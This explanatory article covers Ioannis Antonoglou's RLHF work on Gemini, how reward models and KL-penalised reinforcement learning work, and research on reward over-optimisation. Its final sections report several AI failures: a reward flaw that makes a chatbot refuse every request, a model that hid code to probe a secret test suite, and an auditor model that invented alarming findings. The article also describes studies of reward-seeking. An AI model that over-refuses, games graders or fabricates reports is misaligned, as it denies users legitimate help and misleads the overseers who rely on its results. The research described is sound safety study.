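# Ioannis Antonoglou's reinforcement learning and human-feedback work on Google Gemini

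## Who Antonoglou is and what he led on Gemini

Ioannis Antonoglou is a Greek AI researcher and engineer who worked for about eleven years at DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. He helped build AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and in 2023 he moved to Gemini, Google's language model competing with ChatGPT. In 2024 he left and founded Reflection AI with Misha Laskin, who had worked with him on Gemini. The two founders and their investors tend to say that he "led RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback) in his last job at Google. Google's own list of Gemini contributors and their roles shows him with a narrower title and a co-lead.

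### From Atari to Go

Antonoglou grew up in Thessaloniki, studied artificial intelligence at Edinburgh and joined DeepMind in late 2012 as its 25th employee and the sixth member of its research team, according to *Ioannis Antonoglou*, a profile by Endeavor Greece, an entrepreneurs' network to which he belongs. His first collaborator at DeepMind was Volodymyr Mnih, who built the Deep Q-Network (DQN), a program that learned to play Atari video games from screen pixels. Kosner reports in *The Race to Unlock Superintelligence* that Mnih asked Antonoglou to write a clean version of DQN as a library for the rest of the laboratory.

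DQN learned through reinforcement learning, in which a program chooses actions, receives a score (the reward) for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that scored well. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions.

AlphaGo applied this to Go, where even professionals struggle to explain why one position is better than another. Antonoglou described the design in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou*. A policy network proposed promising moves. It first learned to predict human players' moves from records of their games. It then played against itself, and training made moves that led to a win more likely and moves that led to a loss less likely. A second network, the value network, learned from those self-play games to estimate the chance of winning from any position. During a match, AlphaGo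 used both networks to search through possible continuations.

Much of Antonoglou's job was making AlphaGo fast enough to work. According to Kosner, David Silver, who led the project, had him write the low-level code that ran the networks on graphics processors, and Antonoglou then moved the system to Google's first custom AI chips, which were unreliable. Early versions needed 1,200 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. The version that beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul ran on 48 of the custom chips.

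AlphaZero learned without human games. It started from random play, used search to find better moves than its network alone would have picked, trained the network to imitate those moves, and repeated the cycle until it had mastered Go, chess and shogi. MuZero, which Antonoglou co-led, wasn't given the rules either. It learned from experience to predict only what planning requires, such as the next reward and the value of a future position, and it could play both Atari games and the board games.

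All these programs had a ground-truth reward, a signal that is correct by definition, such as who won a game of Go. A conversation with a chatbot has no such reward, and RLHF is a way to do reinforcement learning without one.

### Gemini 1.0 and the terms of its training

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its success alarmed Google. According to Kosner, this is why Antonoglou moved from the AlphaGo line of research to Gemini. Google launched Gemini 1.0 in December 2023 in three sizes, Ultra, Pro and Nano, which could take in text, images, audio and video. Google didn't release Ultra, the largest, to the public until February 2024, which is probably why Kosner dates Gemini's release to that month.

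Training a model like this has two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text (and, for Gemini, images and audio) from very large datasets. It then has broad knowledge but doesn't yet behave like a good assistant. Post-training is all the training after that, and it is meant to make the model useful to people. It commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers that people wrote or approved.

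RLHF usually follows. Human raters compare two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Engineers use these ratings, called preference data, to train a second model, the reward model, which scores new answers by predicting how people would judge them. The language model, now called the policy, generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the policy to produce answers that score highly. The score serves as the reward, as the final result did in Go, but it can be wrong because it is only a prediction.

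Both founders explain the two stages through AlphaGo. In Sequoia Capital's 2024 podcast *Reflection AI’s Misha Laskin on the AlphaGo Moment for LLMs*, Laskin compared pre-training to AlphaGo's imitation of human players and post-training to the reinforcement learning that followed. Antonoglou drew the same parallel in an interview with Turing Post in early 2026. The comparison is fair for the order of the stages, and it helps explain why Google would want a Go engineer to work on a chatbot. But Laskin pointed out that AlphaGo's reinforcement learning was much more sophisticated than anything then in use on language models, because a noisy reward model cannot support so much optimisation.

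RLHF therefore involves several jobs: collecting the ratings, training the reward model, and running reinforcement learning against that model. A claim to have "led RLHF" could refer to any or all of them.

### Google's contributor list

The Gemini Team's *Gemini* (2023), the technical report Google published with the model, ends with a list of contributors by role. Antonoglou is listed among the leads as "Co-Lead, RL Techniques", a title he shares with Julian Schrittwieser, another DeepMind researcher. Google defines a lead as someone "responsible for the sub-team throughout the project". It treats contributions within a role as equal and orders the names randomly, so the list doesn't rank either man above the other.

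Google revised the report after renaming its Bard chatbot Gemini, and the revised *Gemini* has a longer list. The roles closest to human-feedback training compare as follows.

| Role | December 2023 | Revised report |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training overall | no such title | Slav Petrov |
| Fine-tuning | David Silver, Slav Petrov | David Silver |
| Instruction tuning | Melvin Johnson | Melvin Johnson |
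| RL techniques | Ioannis Antonoglou, Julian Schrittwieser | Ioannis Antonoglou, Julian Schrittwieser |
| Human data | Amelia Glaese | Amelia Glaese |
| Safety | Jilin Chen | Jilin Chen |
| Fine-tuning for the Gemini app | no such title | Hanzhao Lin, YaGuang Li, Yong Cheng |
| Reward modelling | no such title | no such title |

Google listed these titles without job descriptions. Going by ordinary usage, "human data" would cover the ratings and example answers that people supplied, "instruction tuning" the supervised training on such examples, and "RL techniques" the reinforcement learning methods. "Fine-tuning" is the vaguest title and may well have included the others. Silver, one of the two fine-tuning co-leads, had led AlphaGo and AlphaZero and supervised Antonoglou's PhD, so on Gemini Antonoglou was again working close to a more senior colleague from the game-playing work.

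Petrov's new title in the revised report matters more, because Google defines it as responsibility for the technical direction of post-training, which includes RLHF. By then Google was also producing two families of post-trained models, one for its own chat app and one for outside developers, and the app had its own fine-tuning leads.

Both versions list Laskin, under the name Michael Laskin, as a "Core Contributor". Google reserves that label for people with a "significant impact throughout the project", though several hundred people have it.

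### What the founders and their investors say

Laskin said in the 2024 podcast that "Ioannis led the RLHF effort, and I led reward model training". He also called the RLHF team "quite small" and said its members pushed hard largely because Antonoglou inspired them. Antonoglou told Turing Post that he "was leading RLHF for Gemini" before he left. According to Kosner, Antonoglou got the RLHF job first and then asked Laskin, who wanted to join Gemini, to take on reward models.

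The same claim appears in speaker biographies for SXSW London, London Tech Week and RAISE Summit. All three pages, each titled *Ioannis Antonoglou*, contain an identical sentence saying he "led RLHF training" for Gemini. Organisers normally print what a speaker sends them, so the three pages amount to one statement by Antonoglou or his company. Endeavor Greece's profile, which says he led "the team responsible for" RLHF, is little better as a check, because it says he took his first degree at the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki, while the same organisation's podcast page, *Ioannis Antonoglou, Reflection AI* (2025), says he started out at the National Technical University of Athens.

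Sequoia Capital, the venture capital firm behind both podcasts, has been an investor in Reflection AI since 2024. Stephanie Zhan, who co-hosts the podcasts, is one of the partners on the investment, and Kosner is the firm's editorial director. All of them gain if the founders look impressive, and some of their descriptions of Antonoglou reflect this. Zhan introduced him to listeners as the creator of AlphaGo, but a few minutes later Laskin called him "one of the key engineers". Sequoia Capital's announcement of the investment, *Partnering with Reflection*, says he "led the development of MuZero", but Zhan said when interviewing him that he co-led it. The "Co-" in "Co-Lead, RL Techniques" was dropped in the same way.

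Surprisingly, that announcement has the most careful description of the Gemini work. It credits Antonoglou with "a key leadership role in post-training efforts" and describes Laskin as "leading reward model development". The first phrase is consistent with Google's list.

The statements that Antonoglou led RLHF probably all come from Antonoglou and his business partner, Laskin. Kosner also quotes Mnih, a former colleague from outside the company, but Mnih praises Antonoglou's attention to detail on DQN, a decade before Gemini. The wider press does not always lead with Gemini either. When Fortune (2026) reported Silver's departure from Google DeepMind, it introduced the people behind Reflection AI as Silver's colleagues on AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero.

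### How the accounts fit together

The founders' version could still be true. "RL techniques" is most likely the name Google gave to the sub-team that ran the reinforcement learning in RLHF. A small group that trained reward models and optimised Gemini against them would naturally call itself the RLHF team, and call the person who ran it day to day its leader. On this reading, Antonoglou and Schrittwieser headed the sub-team, and Laskin led reward-model training within it, one level below the lowest at which Google gave titles. Kosner writes that Antonoglou recruited Laskin for the job, which supports this reading.

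Other arrangements would also fit the list of titles. Reward modelling might have belonged partly to Glaese's human data team, which supplied the ratings, or to fine-tuning. The list doesn't confirm that Laskin led the work either, although a core contributor could easily have run one component without a printed title.

Where the founders' account and the credit list disagree, the list deserves more weight. Google published it while Antonoglou still worked there and before Reflection AI existed, so nobody wrote it to help the company raise money. Google also kept his title in the revised version, when it had no obvious reason to flatter someone who was leaving for a start-up. But titles are coarse, colleagues negotiate over them, and one person may have done more or less of the work than others with the same title.

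The phrase "led RLHF" leaves out Schrittwieser. It also leaves out Glaese, whose team presumably supplied the human ratings, and Johnson, whose instruction tuning would have produced the model from which reinforcement learning started. Silver and Petrov shared responsibility for fine-tuning, and Petrov later had authority over post-training as a whole. Because the chat app had separate fine-tuning leads, "RLHF for Gemini" may not cover all the human-feedback training behind the public chatbot. Google's record does not support reading the phrase to mean that Antonoglou directed Gemini's post-training.

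### When the work ended

Antonoglou worked on Gemini for at most about fifteen months, going by the dates in Kosner's article, though the scope of his work is harder to establish. Kosner writes that the founders worked together on Gemini 1 and 1.5 "over the next two years", but he also writes that this period began in 2023 and that both men left DeepMind in March 2024.

News of the exit came out before March. The Decoder's *Former Google Deepmind AI researcher launches startup to develop next-generation AI agents* relayed a report by The Information that Antonoglou had left to start a company with Laskin and Sherjil Ozair, who appears as a contributor in the revised Gemini list. The article is undated, but it still calls Google's chatbot Bard, a name Google dropped in February 2024. GeeksforGeeks' *Charting the AI Landscape* (2024), dated 5 February, shows that the news was public by then,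 though it is otherwise a poor source (it describes Antonoglou as running DeepMind's "poetry tools"). March is more likely the month the founders set up the company than the month Antonoglou left.

Google announced Gemini 1.5 in the middle of that February. Antonoglou may well have worked on its training, as Kosner says, but he was already leaving when it appeared. His work on Gemini therefore lasted a little over a year, and Gemini 2.0 and later versions came out after he left.

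## How Gemini 1.0 was trained on human feedback

Google has published only an outline of the training that Antonoglou worked on. The revised *Gemini* describes four stages of post-training: collecting prompts, supervised fine-tuning, training a reward model on raters' feedback, and RLHF. The December 2023 *Gemini* is briefer, but it explains how Google combined helpfulness, factuality and safety in the reward model, which the later description of the stages leaves out. Neither description gives formulas. The standard formulas come from other published work, and Google may have used different ones.

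### Prompts, example answers and ratings

A prompt is what the user has typed, along with any earlier turns of the conversation. According to the revised *Gemini*, Google took prompts from vendors and licensed sources, generated others artificially, and tried to cover a wide range of real uses. Every later stage depends on these prompts. People write example answers to them, raters compare different answers to the same prompt, and reinforcement learning trains the policy on them. If the collection contains no tax questions, for example, no later stage will directly teach the model how to answer one.

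Supervised fine-tuning came next. Human experts wrote some of the example answers and a model generated others. People revised or reviewed the generated answers only "in some cases", so some may have gone into training without human review. For instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit, Google edited generated answers to make sure they complied. Google describes these automatic checks as a way to prepare training data and doesn't mention using them as a reward.

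Raters then compared answers to the same prompt, and also judged answers one at a time. Google relied on comparisons because, for many skills, rating an answer is easier than writing a good one. For example, someone who couldn't write a decent sonnet can often tell which of two is better. Google also found that the value of the ratings depended heavily on which prompts it chose and how it sampled the answers.

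### Turning comparisons into a score

A reward model has to give each answer a number, but a rater who compares two answers only says which is better. The usual way to bridge the gap is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the standard version, in which the probability that a rater prefers one answer depends on the difference between the two scores:

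P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the winning answer, y_l is the losing one, and r is the reward model's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a predicted preference of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising the following loss over all the recorded comparisons:

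loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If the reward model scores the winner 1 higher than the loser, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the loser 1 higher, the loss is 1.31.

The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding 10 to every answer's score would change nothing. A score therefore has no meaning on its own, unlike a win in Go. The correction is proportional to one minus the probability the model gave the rater's choice. That is 0.73 if the model scored the rejected answer 1 point higher, but only 0.05 if it scored the preferred answer 3 points higher. A comparison with an obvious winner therefore changes the reward model very little, which is probably part of why Google found that the sampling of answers mattered so much.

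Google itself has published some evidence that Gemini used this method. The Gemma Team's *Gemma* (2024) describes a family of small open models that Google DeepMind built from Gemini research and released. It reports training a reward function on pairs of preferences under the Bradley–Terry model, "similarly to Gemini". That phrase supports the preference formula but leaves out details such as how Google used the ratings of single answers, which don't fit a pairwise formula.

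### Reinforcement learning against the score

The last stage is reinforcement learning. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the basic rule is to make an answer more likely if it scored better than a baseline, such as the average, and less likely if it scored worse. AlphaGo followed a similar rule in self-play.

Developers don't usually let the policy chase the score freely. The standard objective, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* also sets out, has a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

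maximise: average r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this formula, π is the policy and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, typically the one that SFT produced. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the policy behaves exactly like the starting model, and it grows as the policy favours answers the starting model would rarely have written. The number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised.

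The objective has an exact solution. The best possible policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A lower β makes this policy rely more on the reward model's scores, so errors in those scores matter more. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either of two answers, and one of them scores 1 higher. The best policy writes the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time when β is 1, 88% of the time when β is 0.5, and almost always when β is 0.1.

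The solution also helps explain why SFT comes first. If the starting model gives an answer zero probability, multiplying that probability by any reward still gives zero, so this kind of reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already gives at least occasionally.

OpenAI used the penalty when it trained InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains that OpenAI applied it at every token (a word or piece of a word) to limit over-optimisation of the reward model, where the score keeps rising while real quality falls. Reward models are most reliable on answers like those raters have already seen, and the penalty keeps the policy's answers close to them.

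Google's description of Gemini's RLHF stage mentions neither a KL penalty nor a particular algorithm. One option was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT. PPO limits how much each update can change the policy, and trains an extra model to estimate how good each token was. Another was REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm that doesn't use the extra model. Lambert notes that several research projects later found REINFORCE promising for language models.

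Antonoglou told Sequoia Capital that PPO "was actually exactly what ChatGPT used for RLHF", as an example of a method developed on games that had proved useful elsewhere. He was talking about a competitor's product, so the remark doesn't show that Gemini used PPO. *Gemma* doesn't identify Gemini's algorithm either. The edition of that report covering version 1.1 of the models refers only to "a novel reinforcement learning algorithm", and Gemma had its own training.

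Antonoglou was a co-lead for RL techniques, so the most important omission for judging his work is that Google didn't say what those techniques were.

### The loop between the policy and the reward model

Google repeated the last two of the four stages. The revised *Gemini* paper describes an iterative process in which reinforcement learning "continually pushes the boundaries" of the reward model, while evaluation and new data keep improving the reward model.

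Developers repeat these steps because the policy changes during training. Suppose it starts to answer practical questions with detailed step-by-step plans, which the first group of raters rarely saw. The reward model still scores these plans, but less reliably, so the policy may learn from mistaken scores. Developers therefore collect new answers from the current policy, ask raters to compare them, and retrain the reward model with the new comparisons included. The policy then trains against the corrected scores until it again produces answers that the reward model can't score reliably. The KL penalty slows this drift, and the new ratings correct some of the errors it causes.

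Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe a similar loop at the AI company Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which Google cites for its own RLHF stage. They updated the preference models and policies about once a week with fresh human feedback. They also found that the reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Doubling the gain in reward therefore means moving about four times as far from that model, which makes each further gain harder to trust.

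In its description of the loop, Google does not give a schedule or the number of rounds. It also does not say how many ratings it collected, how large the reward models were, or whether the chat app and the developer models shared them.

It is also unclear how much of the feedback came from people. A figure caption in the revised report refers to "human-AI feedback" without explaining the phrase. Google also built models that imitate human preferences, and used them to guide development and monitor the quality of the live product. The *Gemma* developers similarly used a large model as an automatic rater while they tuned their settings. Human judgement remained the reference point, but some of it probably reached Gemini through models trained to predict it.

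### Balancing refusals with helpful answers

A single score for what raters prefer hides the conflict between helpfulness and safety. Refusing every risky question makes a chatbot safe but not very useful, while answering them all can cause harm.

Google used a multi-headed reward model, according to the December 2023 paper *Gemini*. Such a model is normally one network with several outputs, or heads, each of which gives its own score. Google lists helpfulness, factuality and safety, and says it used a weighted sum of the three. The paper covers this in a single sentence about training the reward model, so the exact arrangement is uncertain. The most natural reading is that the weighted sum served as the overall reward.

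A hypothetical example shows what the weights do. A parent asks how much of an adult painkiller a child can take. One candidate answer is a refusal with a suggestion to call a pharmacist, and the other is a dose with some warnings.

| | Helpfulness | Factuality | Safety | Total with weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
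| Helpful answer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

Changing the weights changes which answer wins, even though the scores in the three middle columns stay the same. The policy learns to give the dose when half the weight is on helpfulness, and to refuse when most of it is on safety. If the weight on factuality stays at 0.2, the switch happens when helpfulness has a weight of about 0.28 and safety about 0.52. Reinforcement learning can also magnify a small lead. Under the standard objective with β at 0.02, the refusal's lead of 0.10 in the last column would multiply its odds against the helpful answer by about 150. Google hasn't published the weights it used, and choosing them is as much a judgement about what the product should do as a technical matter.

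Google found it "critical" to balance training examples where the right response was "I cannot help with that" with examples where the right response was a helpful answer. If refusals won nearly every comparison in the data, the reward model could easily learn that refusing is good in general, and the policy would then refuse harmless requests. Google tested different mixtures on smaller models and reports that the results carried over well to larger ones. It also found that data quality mattered more than quantity.

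For safety, Google listed about 20 types of harm and collected prompts likely to provoke them, some from policy experts and engineers and some from language models. It then had a model revise its own answers and choose between candidates according to written versions of Google's content policies. These answers became SFT examples. The revised *Gemini* adds that Google collected safety-specific preference data and mixed it into the overall reward model's training data. Text-only safety examples did not work for harmful requests that combined text with images, so Google made separate examples for those.

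The December 2023 report says this approach dealt with most of the text harms Google had identified in Gemini Pro, with no perceptible loss of helpfulness. Google gives no figures for the claim. The improvement also came largely from model-written examples, so it isn't good evidence about human feedback.

### What the published results can show

Only one of Google's published results isolates the effect of RLHF. In the revised *Gemini*, raters compared two versions of the chat app's Pro model on image-understanding tasks, one trained with SFT and RLHF and the other with SFT alone. The version with RLHF had a side-by-side (SxS) score of +0.223 ± 0.06. SxS is Google's average of raters' preferences between two models, on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, and a positive score here favours the version with RLHF.

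This is a clear gain, but its size is hard to judge because Google doesn't publish the spread of the ratings. The score would mean that the RLHF version won 57% of the comparisons if every rater had expressed the strongest possible preference, or 72% if every rater had expressed a mild preference worth 0.5. For scale, moving from Gemini Pro to the much larger Ultra in the chat app gained 0.13 on Google's coding prompts, although the two figures are only loosely comparable because the tasks and raters differed.

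RLHF trains a model to give answers that raters prefer, and the result shows that other raters did prefer them. It doesn't show that the descriptions of the images were more accurate, and it doesn't cover text, which was most of what people used the chatbot for. Google states that RLHF improves on SFT in general but gives no figure. *Gemma*, which covers text-only models, likewise reports that both stages were important.

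The factuality results are more striking, but their cause is less clear. Google compared the final version of Gemini Pro with one that had no special factuality training, using three sets of prompts. For the first set, people fact-checked answers to questions that came without a source. For the second, they checked whether answers stuck to a document supplied in the prompt. The third contained unanswerable questions, such as those with a false premise, and an automatic test measured whether the model acknowledged this, which Google calls hedging. Google changed some of the figures between the two versions of its report.

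| | December 2023 | Revised report |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate answers | 7.9% → 3.4% | 6.7% → 3.8% |
| Attribution to the source | 40.2% → 59.7% | 40.2% → 60.0% |
| Correct hedging | 0% → 69.3% | 0% → 69.3% |

Google describes the error rate as "halved" in both versions, but it fell by 57% in the first and 43% in the second, both large improvements. The December 2023 *Gemini* says Google used targeted SFT examples and RLHF together, but doesn't say how much each contributed. The examples probably accounted for much of the initial improvement in hedging, because the earlier version of the model scored 0%, and reinforcement learning has little to reinforce when a model hardly ever does the right thing.

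Google's comparisons with PaLM 2, its previous language model, don't isolate the effect of post-training, because Gemini was also a new and stronger base model. On difficult prompts containing several instructions, a post-trained PaLM 2 followed 59.5% of the individual instructions, Gemini Pro 77.8% and Ultra 87.4%. PaLM 2 followed every instruction in 25.5% of its answers, Pro in 38.5% and Ultra in 54.1%. Better post-training may explain part of these gains, but the gap between Pro and Ultra suggests how much the base model matters, since Google describes the same general post-training process for both. The same problem affects the December 2023 figures, in which raters preferred Gemini Pro to PaLM 2 for creative writing 65.0% of the time and for following instructions 59.2% of the time.

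None of these results measures Antonoglou's own contribution. Even the image-understanding comparison tests the whole RLHF stage, including the ratings and the reward model as well as the reinforcement learning. It also used the chat app's version of Gemini, which had its own fine-tuning leads, so his sub-team may not have run that training. For Gemini 1.0, Google has not published a comparison that isolates the RL techniques by training the same starting model against the same reward model with two different algorithms. Even that comparison would have reflected the work of a team.

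## How a model learns to exploit its reward model

Google kept collecting new ratings during Gemini's training because a policy tends to find answers that its reward model scores too highly. Laskin told Sequoia Capital in 2024 that this is the hardest problem in the field. Without a ground-truth reward, he said, the policy "quickly gets smart enough" to find and exploit holes in the reward model.

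### The chatbot that refuses everything

Laskin's example starts with a chatbot that produces harmful content on some sensitive topics. To stop this, its developers add preference data in which the better response is a polite refusal. They forget to add cases in which the better response to a sensitive question is a useful answer, so every refusal in the data is a good one. The reward model can then predict the raters' choices with a simple rule, that refusing is good. Reinforcement learning then makes refusals more common until the chatbot never answers anything.

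Suppose the starting model refuses 1% of harmless questions, and the reward model scores a refusal 1 point above any other answer. The best policy under the standard RLHF objective refuses about 7% of these questions if β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.5. It refuses 60% if β is 0.2, and 99.6% if β is 0.1.

Ordinary testing could easily miss the flaw. Developers usually check a reward model on comparisons they held back from training, but those come from the same collection and have the same gap.

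Laskin offered the example as an illustration and didn't say it had happened to Gemini. Google's care in balancing refusals with helpful answers suggests the Gemini team knew about the risk. Laskin also suspects that flaws in the data, amplified by bad reward functions, explain many complaints about chatbots that start refusing more often or become politically biased. That is plausible, but he gave no evidence for it.

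### Measuring the decline

Laskin called *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) "very underrated" and said it describes the fundamental problem of post-training. In the paper, Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who all worked at OpenAI, measured how real quality changes as a policy optimises against an imperfect reward model. Asking people to judge the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced them with a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of the labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

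They tried best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, with no further training of the policy. They also tried reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. Under both methods, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

Two simple curves fit the gold scores. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and R is the gain in gold score, then:

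best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α reflects how quickly optimisation improves the answers at first, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. (This β is unrelated to the KL penalty.) With α = 1 and β = 0.1, best-of-n gains 1.6 at d = 2 and reaches its maximum of 2.5 at d = 5. The gain falls back to 1.6 at d = 8 and to zero at d = 10. Beyond that, the answers are worse than with no optimisation. These values only illustrate the shape of the curve, since reaching d = 5 with best-of-n would take about 200 billion answers per prompt.

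The curve for reinforcement learning falls more gently. Whatever the constants, best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice its peak distance, and reinforcement learning does so at about 2.7 times its own. But reinforcement learning also moves the policy much further from the starting model for a similar improvement, so distance is a poor way to compare the two methods. They look much more alike at the same proxy score.

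Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, then ran the experiment with n up to 60,000 and found that it still fit.

They also explain why quality falls instead of levelling off. If the proxy's errors were random noise, optimisation would favour some answers that scored well by luck, but answers would still improve on average. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout that data, so the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than anyone wants. OpenAI had seen this happen in other experiments. Laskin's refusal rule fails in the same way, because it is correct for every example in the data but wrong for most questions outside it.

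### What size, data and repeated rounds change

Larger proxy reward models were harder to exploit, and β fell smoothly as their size increased under both methods. If α stays at 1, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 moves the best-of-n peak from d = 5 to d = 10 and raises the largest gain from 2.5 to 5.

The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same distance. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same.

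Laskin says over-optimisation "happens at all scales, for all algorithms that were tried in that paper". This is accurate, though "all algorithms" means only PPO and best-of-n. He omits the most useful result for someone who trains reward models, which is that larger reward models delay the decline and make it less severe. The paper also gives little support to his picture of a policy that becomes smart enough to cheat, because the larger policy exploited the proxy no more than the smaller one did. However, the paper compared only two policy sizes, and Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could manipulate a reward model deliberately.

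The same problem occurs in methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train the policy directly on preference data. The curve found for reinforcement learning fitted these too, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of real quality.

In OpenAI's experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early, and it didn't produce better answers at any given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings.

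More preference data helps, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much any policy can gain from a fixed set of comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developers allow, the gain grows roughly as:

√(min{log M, K})

The smaller of log M and K sets the limit. If K is smaller, more optimisation could still improve the model. If log M is smaller, the data can't support more optimisation, which would risk exploiting the reward model's errors. Doubling the KL divergence that the data can support therefore requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. The formula closely matched experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons.

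The derivation assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing which answers are good. Google's repeated rounds partly get around this, because each new set of ratings covers the answers the current policy has learned to favour. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of splitting the same total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. For reinforcement learning, this adds βd log k to the gain. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round peaks at a gain of about 1.4 and falls back to zero at d = 7.4, whereas four rounds covering that distance would gain 5.1. They didn't test this prediction, which assumes that the curve stays the same in every round, but it makes repeated rating look like a much better remedy than one very large batch.

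### Why AlphaZero could keep improving

AlphaGo and Gemini both learned first by imitation and then by reinforcement, but AlphaGo had a ground-truth reward. Antonoglou's account of AlphaZero shows how important such a reward is.

Antonoglou told Sequoia Capital that AlphaZero's cycle of search and imitation worked because a policy combined with search is always a stronger player than the policy alone. He said the team could "exchange compute for intelligence", and more computing power reliably produced a better player.

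Antonoglou expects language models to improve in a way similar to AlphaZero. A model would generate several possible answers or plans and learn to imitate those evaluated as best. To evaluate them, he proposes using a reward model or asking the language model itself for feedback on its output, where AlphaZero uses its value network.

Laskin raised the main objection to this in his own interview. He said there is no point in a chess player planning ten moves ahead if the player judges every position badly. He thought RLHF had the same problem in 2024.

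The value network made mistakes too. In the fourth game against Lee Sedol, it rated a brilliant move by Lee as an error and still showed AlphaGo winning. But every self-play game ends in a win or a loss under the rules of Go, so a policy that steers towards positions the value network overrates will lose games, and the network will learn from those losses. Antonoglou said that bigger networks, more self-play and the move to AlphaZero eventually got rid of such blind spots. When a policy steers towards answers that a reward model overrates, there is no game result to correct the error, so the answers keep scoring well until a person notices it.

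Best-of-n sampling, in which a reward model chooses among several attempts, is the simplest version of what Antonoglou proposes, so the OpenAI experiments bear directly on the disagreement. They show that search against a reward model helps at first, contrary to a literal reading of Laskin's chess comparison, but that beyond some point more search makes the answers worse. AlphaZero's method needs an evaluator that keeps improving as the policy does. Laskin said the method would work for everything if there were ground-truth rewards for everything.

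### Automatic checks and model judges

One response is to give reinforcement learning more tasks with a verifiable reward, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass tests. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, a version released after Antonoglou left, describes using verifiable rewards alongside model-based ones, in which a model evaluates the answers. Model-based rewards resemble the feedback Antonoglou had in mind.

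Verifiable rewards don't require predicting human taste, so a model can be optimised much further before errors matter. They don't help with Laskin's sensitive questions, because no program can check whether a refusal was right. Models can also exploit the checks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation by the testing organisation METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a secret test suite.

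Model judges cover more kinds of task, but they have the weaknesses of any reward model. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Claude model at Anthropic to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When each investigation was scored on its own, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. A judge that compared two investigations of the same model was harder to fool. To keep false alarms rare, the researchers still had to include models with nothing wrong with them, which made up half the training in the best version. This is the same kind of problem as Laskin's refusal example, because a policy trained only on cases with something to find can learn to report a problem every time.

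### Models that aim at the grader

None of these failures requires a model to know what a reward is, because training makes high-scoring behaviour more common either way. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking, in which a model gets a high reward through actions its designers didn't intend, from reward-seeking, in which it reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on that. A model can seek reward without hacking it. For example, it might consider faking a test result, conclude that a grader would probably catch it, and do the work properly, in which case its good behaviour depends on the grader.

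Meinke works at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and worked on the study by Højmark and colleagues, a collaboration with OpenAI that tried to measure reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. The researchers told the two apart by changing what a model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the automatic grader scores one style of code higher and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the styles swapped. Since neither style is better, a model that consistently follows the grader in both versions is probably a reward-seeker.

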